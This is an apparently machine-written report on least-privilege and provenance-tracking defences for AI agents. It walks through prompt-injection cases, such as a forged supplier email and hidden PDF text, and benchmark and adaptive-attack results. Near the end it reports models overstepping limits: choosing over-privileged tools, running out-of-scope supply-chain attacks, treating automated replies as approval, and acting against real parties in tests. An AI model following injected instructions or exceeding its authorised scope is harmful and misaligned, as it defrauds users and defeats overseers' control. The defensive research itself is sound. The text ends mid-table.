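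Noyan then combined the classifier with the department ceilings. Together they removed 84.4% of the weighted rights, three times as much as the ceilings alone. This figure overstates the benefit because it includes rights the tasks needed, and the combined system refused a needed right in 23% of tasks. The classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction. A third layer of rules, which forbids risky combinations such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, had no effect when added to the classifier. Without the classifier, the rules trimmed the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of these tasks needed only one right of the forbidden pair, but were blocked because the department's ceiling contained both.

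Training the small classifier took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Noyan did not measure how long the classifier takes to run. All 600 test requests were legitimate, so the tests did not cover requests that an attacker has influenced. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too many rights for such requests.

### Leases assembled from several sources

A classifier that works only from the user's request cannot be misled by a document the service opens later, but it also cannot use what the service learns from that document. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that uses both the request and what the service learns later, and limits what each may decide. IntentCap issues a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation. Each field of the lease can take its value from only one of four sources.

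| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the chosen files, the destinations and the approvals |
| Workflow instructions, such as a manual | The procedure to follow |
| The tool's definition | The form of the call and the scope of its credential |
| Results from tools and files | Observed values, such as the figures in a table |

Suppose a user asks for the tables in two PDF files and for a new issue in a named code repository. A language model drafts the lease. For the repository field, it must point to the words in the user's request that name the repository, and a fixed program checks them. If hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository, the model may copy that name into the draft, but the checker refuses the lease because nothing in the request supports the name. The text of the issue may still come from the PDFs.

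Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from four public benchmarks through the checker. It wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events and allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so the protection depends on keeping the sources apart. They have not yet measured delay, run the system against complete attacks on a working service, or tested it against attackers who adapt to it. The absence of wrong acceptances also depends on the software labeling each source correctly, which is hard when a user pastes a stranger's document into a request. In that case, the prototype refuses to take any destination or approval from the pasted text.

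The invoice service would fit this scheme awkwardly because it runs overnight without anyone naming a payee. It takes the payee from the ledger, but IntentCap would treat that as a tool result and wouldn't let it determine the destination. The finance manager would have to authorise a rule in advance, such as "suppliers with an open ledger entry", so the company would again be writing a policy by hand.

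### Rights that grow and shrink during the task

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that the model itself take into account how much of its budget a right would use. A service starts with a small baseline of rights and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner, by drawing on a budget that refills over time. Each borrowed right expires after a set period, and the service can return it early to save budget.

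The cost per minute depends on how powerful the rights are and how risky the session has become.

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

The power w of a right is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the service makes repeated requests. The multiplier s depends on how many of three conditions, similar to the "lethal trifecta", the session has met: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data or change things outside. One condition makes s equal to 1.5 and two make it 3. The system refuses any right that would cause the session to meet all three, whatever the budget. A condition stays met after the service returns the right, because the model may still have the data in its input.

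In their worked example, an assistant that has read public comments has to fix a fault in a public code repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use 12, because writing meets a second condition. If the assistant reads for six minutes and then borrows the right to write for six more, it uses 93 units, including a small extra amount for its second request. Borrowing both rights for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

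Parkinson and colleagues have not tested any of this on a working model, and their numbers are illustrative. They list as an open question whether models would respond to the prices at all. Separate software enforces the limits even if models do not respond, but the savings depend on their doing so.

Their fixed ceiling would also stop the invoice service from doing the whole job in one session, because the service meets all three conditions. The company would have to approve an exception for each run or split the work between two sessions. One session could read the email, and trusted code could then pass only an invoice number to a second session with access to the ledger and the bank.

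### Showing risky tools only when the task reaches them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a program that chooses which tools the model can see at each step. Every tool has a contract that lists what must be true before the tool runs, what becomes true afterwards, how risky the tool is and which authorisation it needs. The program searches for the sequence of tools that leads from a starting point to a goal with the lowest total score, with an added penalty for risky tools. It then shows the model only the next tool, and hides a risky one until a trusted source has supplied the authorisation. In the invoice service, the payment tool would stay hidden until the ledger lookup had confirmed a match.

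They tested this on RiskGate, a synthetic benchmark of 182 office tasks with 100 tools and pre-written results. The table gives averages for three ways of choosing the visible tools.

| Method | Risky tools visible at each step | Times per task that a risky tool appeared without authorisation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every tool | 26 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Show the next useful tool, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.11 | 100% |
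| Show the next useful tool, with authorisation | 0.18 | 0 | 100% |

The last row depends on the penalty for risk. When Iyer and Suresh Babu set it too low, the program chose short routes through risky tools, found no authorisation for them and stopped. At that setting, it failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. When seven commercially hosted models chose the tools, the authorisation step used about 17% more tokens (the units of text providers usually charge for) than the version that ignores risk.

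The protection fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation, for example if the text of an email can mark its sender as confirmed. The accuracy also depends on work people did beforehand. Someone wrote a contract for each of the 100 tools, two people rated the risks, and every RiskGate task states its goal as a list of facts that must become true. For the invoice service, an engineer can write that goal once. A general assistant would first have to translate each user's sentence into such a list, and an error there would show the model the wrong tools even if every authorisation were valid.

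## Do the limits hold when the service reads hostile text?

Suppose the company has given the invoice service only the rights it needs. The service can pay suppliers on a numbered list, up to a ceiling, with a token that expires in seconds. An attacker owns a firm that once sold the company stationery and is still on the list as supplier 17. The attacker emails the supplier mailbox, posing as supplier 3 and saying that supplier 17 now collects supplier 3's payments. If the email misleads the model, the model requests a payment to supplier 17 for supplier 3's invoice. The payment goes through because the payee is on the list, the amount is under the ceiling and the token is valid.

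Access rights alone cannot stop this payment, because the company may have a good reason to pay supplier 17 next week. The service has become a confused deputy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar case, in which injected text leads a service with permission to send email to put sensitive data in a plausible message.

A legitimate call takes the payee from the ledger, but the fraudulent call took the number 17 from an email that anyone could have written. For the invoice service, a programmer can prevent this by writing a rule that the payee must match the ledger entry. A system that tracks provenance extends this idea to tasks that no programmer foresaw, because its policy can refuse any value from the wrong source.

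### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind built CaMeL (2025) around this idea, starting from Simon Willison's proposal to split the work between a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose a clerk asks the service to pay supplier 3 the amount in the supplier's latest email.

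1. A planning model receives the clerk's request but not the email. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs a fact from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This reading model has no tools and answers in a fixed form, such as a whole number.
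4. The interpreter stores the answer with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy, a Python function that takes the tool, its arguments and their labels and returns a decision with a reason.

The planning model might write this program:

```python
email = read_latest_email(sender="supplier 3")
payee = ask_reader("Which supplier number do we pay?", email, int)
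amount = ask_reader("How many pence are due?", email, int)
pay(payee, amount)
```

The attacker's text cannot add a fifth line to the program, because the planning model finished it before any model read the email. The text can still change the reading model's answer from 3 to 17, and separating the two models does not prevent this. The labels help because they show that `payee` came from an email, so a policy that accepts payees only from the clerk's request or the ledger blocks the call. A better plan would use the number 3 from the clerk's request. The amount would still come from the email, so a policy that also protected amounts would force the plan to look up the amount in the ledger.

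Labels on who may read a value can also prevent leaks through a payment's reference field, which the payee can see. If the label on a ledger line lists only the company's accounts staff as readers, the policy can block sending that line to a supplier.

These labels, called "capabilities" in CaMeL, are records attached to values. The interpreter checks them when it applies the policy, but nobody can use one to open or change anything.

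A CaMeL policy checks one call at a time, as it happens, so it cannot naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as "mark every paid invoice as paid before you finish". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension maps every path the plan could take and checks such rules against the map before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and revises the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe plans.

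### FIDES: labels on a working loop

CaMeL requires a developer to replace the usual loop, in which a model sees each result before it chooses its next call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps the loop and tracks labels through it. Information-flow control is an older security method that labels data and restricts where labeled data may go. FIDES marks each item as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.

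When the system combines two items, it labels the result untrusted if either item is untrusted, and it lets only people who may read both items read the result. For example, if the clerk and the finance manager may read a ledger entry, and the clerk and supplier 3 may read an email, only the clerk may read a summary of both.

Nobody can reliably work out which part of a model's input led to a given output. The cautious rule is therefore to treat everything a model produces after reading an untrusted email as untrusted. Under that rule, a policy that requires payments to come from trusted input would stop the invoice service from paying anyone once it had opened such an email.

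FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the model. It stores the email's text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that variable to a tool or ask a separate model, which has no tools, to extract something from it. FIDES can limit the separate model to answering yes or no or choosing from a list. Such an answer has too little room for an attacker's instructions, so the policy can allow the main model to see it and continue.

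The invoice service would need this option because it has to use an invoice number from an email to find the ledger entry. FIDES labels a tool's result according to both the data the tool reads and the arguments it receives, so an entry found with an untrusted number is untrusted. A policy that required a trusted payee would block honest payments along with fraudulent ones. If the separate model had to choose from a list of open invoice numbers, the company could decide to accept its choice. An attacker could then affect which open invoice the service paid first, but the payee and the amount would come from the ledger.

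### AgentCap: checking chosen arguments

AgentCap, whose single-call tokens appeared earlier, uses a simpler check. The model reads everything, including hostile text. The policy's author marks some arguments as protected and some sources as trusted. The software records which values each source supplied and refuses a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted sources. In Suresh and Gao's example, a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. AgentCap refuses the payment because the recipient doesn't appear in the user's request or any other trusted source.

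This check shows only that a value appears in a trusted source, not that the model took it from there. If the invoice service has already looked up a genuine ledger entry for supplier 17 in the same session, the number 17 appears in a trusted source, so the fraudulent payment would pass under the rule that Suresh and Gao describe. Starting a separate run for each invoice would prevent this.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | AgentCap |
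|---|---|---|---|
| What the model that requests payments can read | The user's request | Trusted data and the names of hidden variables | Everything |
| What happens to a payee taken from an email | Refused if the policy requires a trusted source | Refused if the policy requires a trusted payee | Refused unless a trusted source in the session contains the same value |
| What a developer has to change | The whole agent | The loop that runs the model | The connection to the tools |

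### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers have tested all three systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 legitimate tasks, including paying a bill stored in a text file, which is close to the invoice service's job. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in its setting and places the attack in data that the service will read while doing the task.

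The first version had 629 such pairs. The version that Suresh and Gao used has 949, with the same number of legitimate tasks. For each system, researchers usually report three figures:

- clean utility, the share of the 97 tasks the system completes when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the legitimate task
- attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal

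AgentDojo uses ordinary code to score each run, mostly by comparing the simulated accounts before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an attack that misleads the service might also mislead the judge. But when Costa and colleagues checked the apparent successes by hand, they found that the policy had blocked some of those attacks.

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that CaMeL's plans for them contained about five tool calls on average, compared with about 41 for tasks in which a model operates a computer's screen and keyboard. AgentDojo results may therefore be weak evidence about long jobs.

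### What CaMeL and FIDES cost

CaMeL has stopped nearly every AgentDojo attack in the published tests, but the share of tasks it completes has varied widely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the current figures from CaMeL's developers, measured with OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended system, and no attack of the kinds it is designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended system.

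Other models did worse with CaMeL. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier CaMeL results for each setting. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, and one attack out of 963 succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed about half the tasks in three settings and only 1.4% in the travel agency setting. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code for a comparison with a rival system. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 clean tasks. The adaptation may explain some of the unfinished tasks.

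Costa and colleagues' results show where such losses come from. The table gives the percentage of clean tasks completed with GPT-4o. The middle column is for an ordinary loop with labels and a policy added but no data hidden.

| Setting | Ordinary loop, no policy | Ordinary loop with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel agency | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
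| Bank | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without a policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary loop. With the policy, Costa and colleagues found no real successes against any of their designs. The policy reduced the number of tasks the ordinary loop completed most in Slack and in the bank. Many of the bank tasks require the service to read a file and follow its instructions. Anyone who can write to the file can then choose what the service does, so the policy blocks the resulting payment even when the instructions are legitimate. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended. In the travel agency, the policy allowed most of the necessary calls, but FIDES failed tasks because GPT-4o handled the hidden variables badly. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

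### AgentCap's results and the comparison with Progent

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases and gives the model prepared tool results instead of running a whole task.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentCap | Utility under attack, undefended | Utility under attack, AgentCap | Fall in clean utility |
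|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% | 5.9 points |

On AgentDojo, the two drops in clean utility are three and seven tasks out of 97. A single run cannot show whether AgentCap or chance caused differences that small.

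Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, which uses a language model to draft its policies. AgentCap had the lower attack success rate with both models. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35% of clean tasks and Progent completed 68.04%. Under attack, AgentCap completed 74.88% and Progent 59.64%. Suresh and Gao attribute the gap in completed tasks to Progent's generated rules, which list the values that the model expects an argument to take. If a legitimate task turns up a different value, Progent refuses the call, whereas AgentCap accepts any value that a trusted source supports.

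Progent did better in its developers' tests. Shi and colleagues reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing utility, even with a simulated user who approved every request for more rights. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The two teams used different versions of the benchmark, and Suresh and Gao restored two travel attacks that Progent's released code leaves out. Shi's team also had an interest in promoting Progent, and Suresh and Gao had an interest in beating it, so its true effect on utility probably lies somewhere between the two results.

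### The attacks that got through

The attacks that still worked against AgentCap with GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to change the model's reply to the user, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. In others, the attacker chose an argument that the policy did not protect. In the rest, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value came through a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

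The invoice service could suffer from all three. The attacker could make it tell the finance manager that supplier 3 has agreed to a later payment date. If the policy protects the payee but not the amount, the attacker could use supplier 3's hijacked mailbox to inflate a bill. And if the ledger has a notes column that staff fill by pasting from suppliers' emails, a policy that trusts the whole ledger also trusts that column.

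Suresh and Gao call the last two groups policy gaps rather than enforcement failures. That describes the software fairly, but the company loses the same money either way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises similar limits for Progent, which does not cover attacks on text output and whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

The zero for GPT-5.4 probably reflects, in part, the model's own resistance to attacks, which access rules were supposed to make unnecessary. Suresh and Gao wrote one policy for each AgentDojo setting and froze it before the runs, which implies that both models ran under the same policies. If so, the gaps that let attacks through with GPT-4o were still there with GPT-5.4, but no attack got through them on that run.

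### How much a zero can prove

If each attack had the same chance p of succeeding, and the attacks were independent, the chance of seeing no success in 949 attempts would be

(1 − p)^949

If attacks succeeded 0.32% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 949 attempts would be about 5%. A result of 0 out of 949 therefore gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below roughly 0.3%, but only for attacks of the same kind.

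The attempts were not independent either, because AgentDojo reuses a small set of attacker goals across many tasks. Costa and colleagues counted 36 goals in the version they used. If all the attacks with the same goal succeeded or failed together, the 949 cases would carry only as much information as 36, and the same calculation would only put the rate below about 8%. The correct upper bound is presumably between this one and the one that assumes independence.

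Even a 0.3% success rate is high for a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A provable rule on payees would block every attempt to break it, however many emails the attacker sent.

A company should expect less favorable figures than these, for three reasons. First, Suresh and Gao ran each condition once. Second, they wrote the policies themselves, using AgentDojo's descriptions of its tools and legitimate tasks, so they knew in advance every job the service would have to do. The developer of a general assistant would have no such list. They did not, however, tune the policies to the attacks or change them after seeing results. Third, the attacks were fixed in advance. When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, they warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that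 stops any specific attack without being robust.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) could test enforcement directly on only 609 of the 949 pairs. The test inserts the attacker's tool call into the run, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions, but the benchmark's reference solutions list no tool call for the other 340 pairs.

### Attackers who adapt

Defenses that rely on the model or on detecting hostile text have done badly against attackers who adapt after each failure. Narisetty and colleagues cite an evaluation of twelve such published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

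The best independent test of CaMeL and Progent is *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten defenses on five main models against an adaptive automated attacker that saw only whether each attempt had succeeded. Members of the team had helped build three of the other defenses, but not CaMeL or Progent. On GPT-4o-mini, one filter designed to detect injected text blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker got through it 28% of the time. On the same model, the attacker succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time.

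Ma and colleagues rated CaMeL the most effective of the ten defenses overall, but it reduced clean utility the most on four of the five models. They expect rewording an attack not to help against a system that tracks information flow, provided that its policies are correct. Adapting the attack did help against DRIFT, a defense that uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

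They also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside text. In the first kind, the user gives every detail. In the second, the user names the action but leaves details such as the payee and the amount to a file, as the invoice service's owner does. In the third, the user also leaves the choice of action to the text, for example by asking the service to do everything on a to-do list. When GPT-4o-mini ran without a defense, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases of the third kind, against 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds, partly by allowing only tools that read data on many of the to-do-list tasks, which also blocks actions the user wanted.

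Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller test of Progent with an adaptive attacker and a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and the study has not been peer reviewed. They acknowledge that their attack may have been weak. They also did not test an attack confined to actions the policy already allowed, such as paying supplier 17 the money owed to supplier 3.

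Checks in ordinary code have held up on a simpler problem, which is stopping a model from leaking secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to run more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result supports enforcement outside the model, but it doesn't show that any particular payment policy is right, because recognizing a known secret in a reply is much easier than deciding whether a payment is legitimate.

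The result does not carry over easily to a service that works through shell commands. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent's rules and a CaMeL-style design to a coding agent that issues free-form commands, and tested them with five models on 200 attacked cases for each arrangement. Neither gave a measurable gain in security. The study limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, and a closer copy of CaMeL might do better. But a shell command is harder to check than a payment call, which has a labeled field for the payee, because the enforcement point must first find the target within a single string.

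### When the labels are wrong or incomplete

Provenance tracking depends on someone labeling each source correctly. In the version of FIDES that Narisetty and colleagues describe as deployed, unlabeled data counts as trusted, so a forgotten label opens a gap without causing any visible failure. If unlabeled data counted as untrusted, a forgotten label would make legitimate tasks fail, and someone would notice.

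Information can also leak through what a system does, even when every call obeys the policy. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system. FIDES controls the data passed directly into a tool's arguments, but someone who can watch the sequence of calls may still learn something about the data behind them. For example, if the service sends supplier 3 a reminder only when its balance is below a certain figure, the reminder reveals something about the balance.

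In some tasks, untrusted text has to determine what the service does, as when a user asks it to add any meeting requested by email to a calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such an action, but most of Anthropic's testers accepted approval prompts even when the command was dangerous.

For the invoice service, the most likely labeling error is in the ledger. Suppose the company later lets the service enter new invoices from emails into the ledger and pay them the following night. The attacker's payee would then come from the ledger, a trusted source, and pass every check described here. Suresh and Gao list tracking provenance through stored memory and across sessions as future work. Until a system can do that, the company has to store the origin of each ledger entry beside it, or have a person confirm new entries before the service may pay them.

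## How often do AI services hold excess rights or go beyond their task?

Most of the checks described so far exist only as research systems, and they protect a company only if its own developers add them. Without them, a service may hold more rights than its task needs. For example, an invoice service may have a token for the whole accounting system. The service's model may also try to go beyond its task, for instance by trying to pay a bill that nobody asked it to pay. Researchers have measured these two problems separately, and a company can infer little about one from a figure for the other.

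### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers usually build AI services with an agent framework, a library that passes text to the model and runs the tool calls it requests. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for ordinary code that, before a tool runs, compares the values in the call, such as the payee, with a policy and refuses the call if they don't match.

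All three frameworks let the developer choose which tools the model can see. These lists of visible tools are the "capability gates" of the title and are unrelated to unforgeable references. None of the frameworks checked the values by default.

| Framework | What happens to a call by default | What the developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The code finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it | A step that asks a person to approve the call |
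| LlamaIndex | The code checks that a tool of that name exists and runs it with the model's arguments | An approval step written into the tool itself |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The code passes on the model's values for amount, customer and redirect address, within a fixed list of actions and the limits of the Stripe key | A narrower list or a narrower key |

Checking that a payment request is well formed can't catch fraud, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as a supplier's. To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a hostile call to change a shop's payout account and sent it through LangChain's normal route to a mock payment system, which changed the account. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Neither test used a model, so they show what the frameworks do with a bad call, not how often models produce one.

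ScopeGate, an enforcement point that Mellafe Zuvic built, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. An early version of ScopeGate had the same bug as the payment object shown earlier and let an amount of "not a number" past its limit.

The audit covered only public code, and Stripe's own servers may apply further checks. Mellafe Zuvic treats the results as design choices that leave the check to the developer, not as security flaws. The results therefore show that a service lacks the check unless its developer adds it, but not how many working services lack it.

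Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion in *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026). They ran scripted calls through LangGraph, read the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's authorization rules. By default, none of the three frameworks limited what a misled service could do or narrowed the rights it passed to helpers. MCP did somewhat better, mainly because each of its tokens is meant for one server. They also credit MCP with short-lived tokens, but its specification only recommends them.

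Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for VotalAI, a company that sells access controls for AI systems, simulated a company with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper could take all of them with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average under their own broker. The first number follows from their assumption that every helper receives the same all-powerful token, so it illustrates the danger of that practice but doesn't measure how many companies follow it.

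In November, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still cited the June audit as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research. It also describes a way for a service to exceed its authority that a list of its rights would not show. When a service retries a step or resumes after a crash, the software that issues tokens may create a new single-use one for an approval the service has already used. The supplier could then be paid twice when the finance manager approved only one payment. To prevent this, the software has to keep a lasting count of how often the service has used each approval.

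### One token for every repository

Even a careful developer can give a service far too many rights if the credential is broad. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub's MCP server and logs in with an older type of access token that carries the scope `repo`. This token opens all of the user's repositories to the assistant, and the server supplies roughly 40 tools for working in them, including 16 that can make changes.

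The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools in that repository alone. Elsewhere in the paper, the user has access to 50 repositories. If every tool worked in all of them, the assistant would have about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but the task would need only two.

In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported that a hostile instruction in a public repository could steer an assistant into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a newer type of token, limited to reading the one repository, would have prevented the attack. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which needs the right to change code, and the one after that might concern another repository. A user who has to create a new token for each request has a reason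 to keep a single broad token instead.

### Measurements of excess rights

The largest measurements of excess rights concern ordinary software and accounts. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated scripts that build and test code, in which 99.8% had more rights than they needed. They also cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis, which found that accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft sells access-control products and published the figure in a post announcing new security features. Counting unused permissions as excess also overstates the problem somewhat, because an account may need a right that it uses once a year.

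Neither figure describes AI services. They matter here because companies often run AI services under existing accounts.

The AgentBound tests described earlier allow a rough estimate for MCP servers. A typical server in those tests needed about three of the 17 kinds of permission scored. A server that runs as an ordinary program under the user's login can potentially use most of the 17, although some operating systems ask the user before allowing access to the camera or microphone. On that basis, up to 14 of the 17 are excess. The estimate comes from 48 popular servers and counts permission to use the speaker the same as permission to delete files, so it is a poor guide to how much damage the excess could do.

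### Choosing a broad tool when a narrow one would do

Excess rights are more dangerous if models tend to use them, and many models do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 invented tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had broader rights than the others. To answer a question about a calendar, a model might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can also reach the user's email and files. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, itself one of the eleven models tested, judged whether the narrower tools were sufficient, and human reviewers then checked the tasks that passed.

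Six of the eleven models tested used a broader tool than necessary in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9% of them, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The most common excesses were using administrator rights and skipping a safety check, and the least common was acting on more users or systems than the task required.

The problem got worse when the researchers made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying a single narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

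Yang and colleagues counted every switch as excessive while a narrow tool remained untried, which is a strict standard when two tools have just failed. The rates are probably also lower in ordinary use, where tools fail less often than these did. But if the invoice service has one tool for looking up a ledger entry and another for exporting the whole ledger, the model could still export everything when a lookup times out. The company can prevent this by not supplying the export tool.

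Telling a model what rights its tools have helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and showed them how much privilege each tool carried. This reduced choices of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed the switch to broader tools until the narrow ones had failed.

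### Models that go beyond the task

A model can exceed its task because an attacker steers it, or because it pursues its user's goal by means the user did not authorise. Mellafe Zuvic's paper reports a companion test of steering in 27 models, in which the attacker's text presented a forbidden call as a required step in the user's task. The 15 leading models attempted the call in 18.9% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. Individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. Mellafe Zuvic assumes, based only on price, that companies use the cheaper models for high-volume work such as handling invoices.

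In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, was given a security task with a limited scope and no attacker was present. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside that scope, tampering with code other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5's result is weaker evidence because it faced a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

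AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, and every target was simulated. AISI said the main limitation was the model's awareness of the simulation, since a model that notices signs of a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

The instructions only partly restrained the model. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. In some runs, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

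Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The ambiguous reply makes these runs harder to interpret, but a service that runs overnight could easily receive one like it. The exchange would not change an enforcement point's decision, because the reply does not add a target to the policy.

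AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs of seven models in July. AISI had deliberately given the models access to the live internet and switched off the classifiers. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

In some runs, this happened because the task was badly worded and led the model to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. In others, the model had everything it needed and exceeded the limits anyway. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, thinking the instruction unnecessary. Later runs also found and reused material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent, and nine cases in 43 runs is not a reliable rate even for this test.

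### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI ran both models on simulated versions of internal programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol over 54,218 tasks.

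| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
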